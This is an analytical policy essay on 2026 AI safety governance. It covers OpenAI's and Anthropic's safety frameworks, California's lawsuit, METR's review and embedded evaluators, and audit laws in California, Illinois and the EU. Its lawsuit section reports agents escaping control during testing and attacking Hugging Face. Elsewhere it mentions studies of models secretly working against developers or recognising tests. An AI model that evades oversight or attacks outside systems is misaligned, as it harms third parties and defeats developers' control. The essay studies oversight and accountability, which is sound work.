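Not For Private Gain also objects to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how it complies with California and EU law, calling it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can face penalties in California for violating the newer framework, which omits the rule about halting development at the Critical level. The newer framework applies mainly to models released outside the company, with some coverage of internal models that might evade oversight.

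When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may intend to follow that stricter policy, but it can rewrite the policy itself, and the document gives the state less to enforce.

### California's lawsuit and the outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and other failures. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'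 Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these self-reported incidents are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta's office had also signed the 2025 memorandum, and the defendants include the nonprofit whose board committee is supposed to oversee safety. But the suit rests on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Those penalties would hardly matter to OpenAI unless the court counted an enormous number of violations, so an order changing how the company trains and tests models could matter far more.

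An OpenAI spokesman responded that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims. If other developers do have the same problem, that wouldn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, but it might be a reason to prefer a rule for the whole industry.

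The same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four will get access to some of the models, source code, training data and monitoring systems that OpenAI's own researchers use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect such behaviour. OpenAI links this work to its commitments under September's White House accord.

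In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

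## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and outside review

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a published Responsible Scaling Policy for the most serious dangers of its work. The policy sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards that each one calls for. For each major model, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether work on it can continue. Outside reviewers see some of the evidence and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a project. Anthropic can amend the policy, and in February 2026 it withdrew the policy's central promise.

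### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the containment levels for biology laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summarised the policy as a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

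Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to following the recommendations for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has four thresholds.

| A model crosses the threshold if it can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
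|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, such as filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams can't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
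| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it won't |
| Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Start ambitious security projects, log all important AI development and publish reports that outsiders have reviewed | Make a strong argument that covers attacks by states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

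Version 3.0 also added two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, based on a comparison that it ran and judged itself.

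Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all the models it offers to the public, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

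Anthropic still promises to delay work in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises require strong evidence about other companies, which keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic does not have to delay if it is unsure what they are doing.

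The argument for this exception is reasonable for one company, but the exception works badly if every developer adopts it. Two developers could each continue with inadequate safeguards because the other was doing so. A lot depends on whether a company that pauses influences the others. Anthropic's first policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, but publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

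In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. He still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on, and argues that breaking it will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. In a second post, he describes version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

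### Rules that the company can rewrite

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

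Several changes to the policy came at times convenient for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its stricter security standard had to stop. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

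Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Since the July change, the overall pace of progress must have risen for a model to cross the threshold. It is not enough that progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July.

Each of these changes may have been an improvement. Anthropic learned from its tests that some rules were vague or measured the wrong thing, and a company that could never correct such rules would have to keep following them. Some amendments also restrict the company more, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the Trust power over outside reviews. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, even under the narrower definition.

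Outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule change is a correction or an excuse when the same people write the rule, know the test results and want to release the model. A self-imposed rule still has some value because the company has to change it in public and explain why. Employees and critics can then compare the versions, as they did in February, but embarrassment is a weak penalty when a model may be worth billions of dollars.

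Anthropic could make the rules more credible while keeping the ability to change them. It could require several months' notice before a looser rule takes effect, or keep models already in training under the old rule. It could also require the Trust's consent to amendments instead of only consulting it.

### Who can refuse

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it sees | Power to refuse under the policy |
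|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, as the officer is an employee | The full risk assessment | Shares the final decision with the chief executive |
| Board | The Trust and other shareholders | The Risk Report, internal feedback and the decision | Only in one kind of case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees, after Anthropic chose the first ones | The same, plus regular briefings | The same as the board, and it can reject an outside reviewer |
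| Outside reviewer | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The Risk Report with minimal redactions | None |

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the danger. This exception is sensible, since that argument can be used to justify almost anything. In other cases, the policy does not make a project wait for the board's approval, though the board could still use its ordinary authority over the chief executive. OpenAI's board committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

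Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 with trustees who had no financial stake in the company. Under the original rules, they were to serve one-year terms, choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, and eventually elect a majority of the board. This makes them more independent of investors than ordinary directors are, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

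The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by which time the company has usually made its decision.

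### The findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new kinds. It rated the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low.

Treating CB-1 as reached means keeping the filters, access controls and security measures that Anthropic already uses. If this is too cautious, some legitimate biologists will be refused help unnecessarily. A mistake about CB-2 would be more dangerous, because a well-funded team might get help that the existing filters don't block. Even so, Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is mainly to apply the same protections to more uses. It includes much stronger security only in its recommendations for the industry.

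Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the finding on misalignment with a longer chain of reasoning about the models it covered in August. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have shown up in its tests. It adds that monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. One weakness it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, several of these claims would fail together, because they rely on the same tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can't count as independent.

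Outside groups have checked parts of the August Risk Report, which came out before Opus 5.5. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in October. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research. These reviews can show whether Anthropic's methods are sound, but they don't confirm the individual findings for Opus 5.5.

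Automated research was also the closest call. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with the policy's threshold of two.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the data included test scores for unreleased models and that METR had also interviewed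 researchers.

The disagreement is about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a developer would have to achieve about an 81-fold increase in a single year to double the rate.

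METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because the interval extends well above and below two, the scores alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that AI, not faster growth in training compute, caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings and the policy and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

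Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. This figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. Even if the figure were right, progress would not necessarily be 12 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and researchers can be very productive at tasks that matter little.

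Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That is a real danger, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions.

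On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. An earlier version of its share prospectus had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

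Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as what Anthropic has already observed. But they leave a gap in the rules, because the requirement for outside review depends on a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company without having such a model yet. The timing also doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the company was already preparing its own analysis.

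METR's work also shows how hard it is for a review to keep up with model development. METR investigated for 11 weeks and published its conclusions 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. A reviewer with no standing access has to learn how the company works, negotiate for data and agree on redactions, and by the time it finishes, the decision may no longer matter.

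### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a remedy for this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

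The first partner Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. The Indian experiment with pollution auditors supports that view.

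METR joined in October, and its arrangement is stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. Six of its staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

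Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories, which it fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was cut. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

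Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to cuts. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company. But Anthropic still chooses them, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

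Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell replies that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff can only report what they find.

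Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that evaluators verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A finding that one claim is false would be harder to ignore than a general expression of concern.

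OpenAI took longer to act on its pledge. It had not presented a plan when Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, and it signed agreements with outside assessors only in mid-November. By December, both companies had agreed to let outsiders work with internal systems, though on different terms. None of the evaluators had a published right to stop a training run or a release.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Like OpenAI's September pause, this one was voluntary, and Anthropic decides when to resume.

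*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, which is enough time for evaluators already inside the company to examine the model. The wait would be a stronger safeguard if Anthropic could not end it until the evaluators had reported.

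## Outside reviewers in the laws of California, Illinois and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit the evaluators working inside them. Recent laws in California, Illinois and the European Union give outside reviewers a legal role. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California will approve and register auditors, but developers won't have to hire one. In the European Union, independent experts can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can test the model and order it off the market. Of the three, only the EU's laws allow a bad finding to lead to an order that stops a release, and the Commission rather than the experts makes that decision.

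### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and its law goes further than the other two by requiring an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements, which include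 following its own framework.

The law lists the topics, but the developer decides what to promise about each. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to consider further safeguards. The second company will find it much easier to pass its audit. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks, although they must publish them, and must justify any material change within 30 days.

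The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't require a developer to keep the same auditor, so a company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year.

Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The law refers only to "materials" and does not specify whether an auditor may run tests on a model, so this may depend on the contract.

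Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so they may have to decide whether to act on a serious finding without seeing all the evidence for it.

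A bad audit report doesn't stop a developer from training or releasing a model, but it may help the attorney general sue the developer for breaking its framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2027, however, the law bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts.

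A good report gives a developer no immunity or other legal benefit under the Act, though the developer could still show it to customers, insurers or a court.

An annual audit is also too slow to serve as case review. At the recent pace, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index would change about seven times between audits. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a required test, but by then the model may have been on sale for months. Audits are better suited to checking whether a company reliably follows its procedures, which matters for every later model.

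The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. From 2029 the emergency management agency will report on the incidents every year and may recommend changes to the law. The agency does not have to analyse the audits, although several audits with the same finding would be a good reason to change the rules.

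### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

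An applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff and works independently of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards.

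As in Illinois, the developer may choose the reviewer and pay it at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the outcome. The law gives the reviewer no right of access, so it can see only what the developer agrees to show. A bad finding has no automatic consequence. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report its findings.

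The legal benefit of a review shrank as California's SB 813 went through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft that would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified AI system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another early version in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In both versions, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify the AI.

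Later drafts replaced this scheme with a state commission on AI standards, which was still in the bill when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard *SB 813* (2026) on 1 July. The final law has no commission, certification of models or presumption of care. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

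Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could point out that an approved organisation had audited it six months earlier, and the hospital could answer that the auditor had warned of weak monitoring and the developer did nothing. The court would have to weigh both arguments, whereas under the first draft a certificate would have ended the hospital's claim.

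Dropping immunity was probably right, because little is known about which safety tests predict real harm. If a certificate protected companies from billions of dollars in claims, they would look for the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed as a result would bear the losses. But the final law gives developers little reason to volunteer. A careful developer gains some evidence for a future trial, but a careless one has reason to stay out, since the review would create a document that might be used against it.

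A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. A registered auditor must not assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules don't have to meet the separate independence standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

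The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must describe gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access, which would be useful for the public to know. The legislature also weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company can apply once the audit ends.

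### The Commission and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Act puts a public authority, the European Commission, in charge of enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

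A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter generally calls for independent evaluators, chosen by the developer, to test a model in addition to the developer's own tests. Exceptions apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer itself decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and promises to go ahead only if they are.

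The scientific panel is more independent. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for it, all of whom must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or thinks that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. This gives the EU a way to identify dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. The panel may ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but it can't demand them itself.

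Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate the model after an alert, or without one if, for example, the developer's documents do not show whether it has complied. The Commission may ask for access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

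The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The largest penalty for a single violation under Illinois law is $3 million.

The EU's powers are much weaker before a model reaches the market. The Act gives no express power to halt a training run, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so withdrawing a product would have come too late. The panel also relies on the Commission to act on its alerts. The Commission doesn't depend on developers for money, but it wants Europe to have a strong AI industry and may hesitate to remove a model that thousands of European companies use.

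| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The state approves reviewers, who propose their own methods | The developer, within topics set by law | The AI Act, with a voluntary code that explains it |
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The developer under the code, the Commission for its own evaluations |
| What the reviewer may see | Whatever the developer agrees to | All materials reasonably needed | In a Commission evaluation, the model and even its source code |
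| Whether a bad finding stops training or release | No | No, but it may lead to a penalty | The Commission can take a model off the market, but has no express power over training |
| Legal benefit of a good finding | A court may consider that an audit took place | None | Following the code helps to show compliance |

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

California and Illinois both let the company under review choose and pay the reviewer. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed how the auditors got their work.

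The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed beforehand that the existing audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

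- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Technical staff from independent agencies measured again after a random 20% of the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The re-checks showed that under the old system, auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true pollution levels were usually higher. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

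About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured emissions at all the plants and found that the group with the new audits also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant. If the readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the range to a level that about 42% of plants were already below. The improvement was modest, but the experiment did not change the pollution limits or the penalties for exceeding them.

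In a second part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues tested whether more government inspections would help by doubling them at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations and threatened more plants with closure, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because a plant was still several steps from a penalty after an inspection.

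The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, since an auditor with a secure fee could still save money by inventing readings. The experiment also can't show whether auditors would have found new ways to cheat if the system had lasted ten years.

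### How far the experiment applies to AI

The American laws keep the main feature that the experiment removed. Both forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who depends on repeat business still has a reason to give the client the result it wants. Neither law provides for random re-checks. California can withdraw its approval from an organisation that does poor work, which gives auditors a reason to be careful, but the agency must first discover the poor work. Complaints are a weak substitute for re-checks, because a client who received a favourable report has no reason to complain.

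The Commission's own evaluations come closest to the Gujarat reform because the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluators, unlike in the outside evaluations under the code of practice.

The results may not apply to AI, mainly because pollution is much easier to measure. A technician can sample the air from a chimney in 30 to 45 minutes and compare it with a legal limit. If a second technician finds twice as much pollution a few days later, the first report was probably false. But two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, so a different answer from a second review doesn't show that anyone lied.

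Some parts of an AI audit are closer to measuring pollution, because a second team can check the results. It can rerun a test on the same version of a model, check the logs to see whether a safety filter was on, or confirm that an employee signed the required approval before release. An auditor who reports these things falsely faces a risk of being caught similar to the one the Gujarat auditors faced. Regulators could start with these re-checks and let a review committee judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

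Re-checking also works better when there are many audits. If an auditor falsifies ten audits and an agency re-checks a random 20% of all audits, the chance that it re-checks at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A state with eight large AI developers would have only eight audits a year, and a single false one would have a 20% chance of being re-checked. The state could instead re-check parts of every audit, which would be affordable with so few developers.

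The small number of developers also worsens the conflict of interest. An auditor with 50 factories as clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor with six equally large AI clients would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Assigning auditors at random would remove this pressure, but few firms have the necessary skills, and some may already advise the developers. A random choice between two or three firms would be better than the developer's own choice if a regulator paid the fee and the firm couldn't lose future work because of an unwelcome report.

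Secrecy is another difference. A developer has good reasons not to let a randomly chosen firm handle files that would help a thief copy its best model. This supports security checks on everyone in the pool of auditors, and reading rooms like those the Illinois law allows. But it doesn't justify letting the developer choose the auditor, because a regulator can apply the same security rules to anyone it assigns.

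AI companies may also have more to lose from a scandal than a small dye factory, and a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect, so AI audits may be more honest than Gujarat's were. But a favourable report is also worth far more money. No one has run a similar experiment with AI audits. Illinois could do so fairly cheaply by paying for a second, randomly assigned reviewer to check some of each developer's claims.

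### A federal plan with government examiners first

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposed a federal system that would use private reviewers only after the government had built its own expertise. The system would cover developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

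Developers would still write safety frameworks, but the government would set minimum standards for them. A framework would have to cover five areas: weapons that could cause mass casualties, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Regulators could add areas but not remove any. They could change technical requirements as the science improved, but each new set of standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the last.

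That last rule would stop a company or a friendly regulator from gradually weakening the standards. It would also make it harder to correct a rule that turned out to be too strict. NIH relaxed its biosafety rules after experiments showed that a common laboratory strain was less dangerous than scientists had feared. ARI's plan seems to allow similar changes if the regulator can show that they don't reduce safety, but that will be difficult to prove for models whose risks nobody can measure well.

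Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal standards (adequacy). The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass it. ARI would never let private firms judge adequacy, because that judgement affects public policy.

Private firms could take over some compliance checks in three phases.

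| Phase | Who examines each area of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government alone |
| 2 | The government and an accredited firm chosen by the developer |
| 3 | One accredited firm chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government |

The government would move an area to the next phase only after certifying that enough qualified firms existed. It would keep doing some examinations in every phase so that its staff could repeat a firm's work and recognise mistakes. ARI models this partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

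The third phase includes part of the Gujarat reform. The developer could still pick a lenient firm, but a second firm that it had not picked would examine the same area. If firms chosen by developers regularly found fewer problems than the assigned ones, the government would have good evidence that some were understating problems. The plan would be stronger if the government also chose the assigned firms at random and paid them from a central fund.

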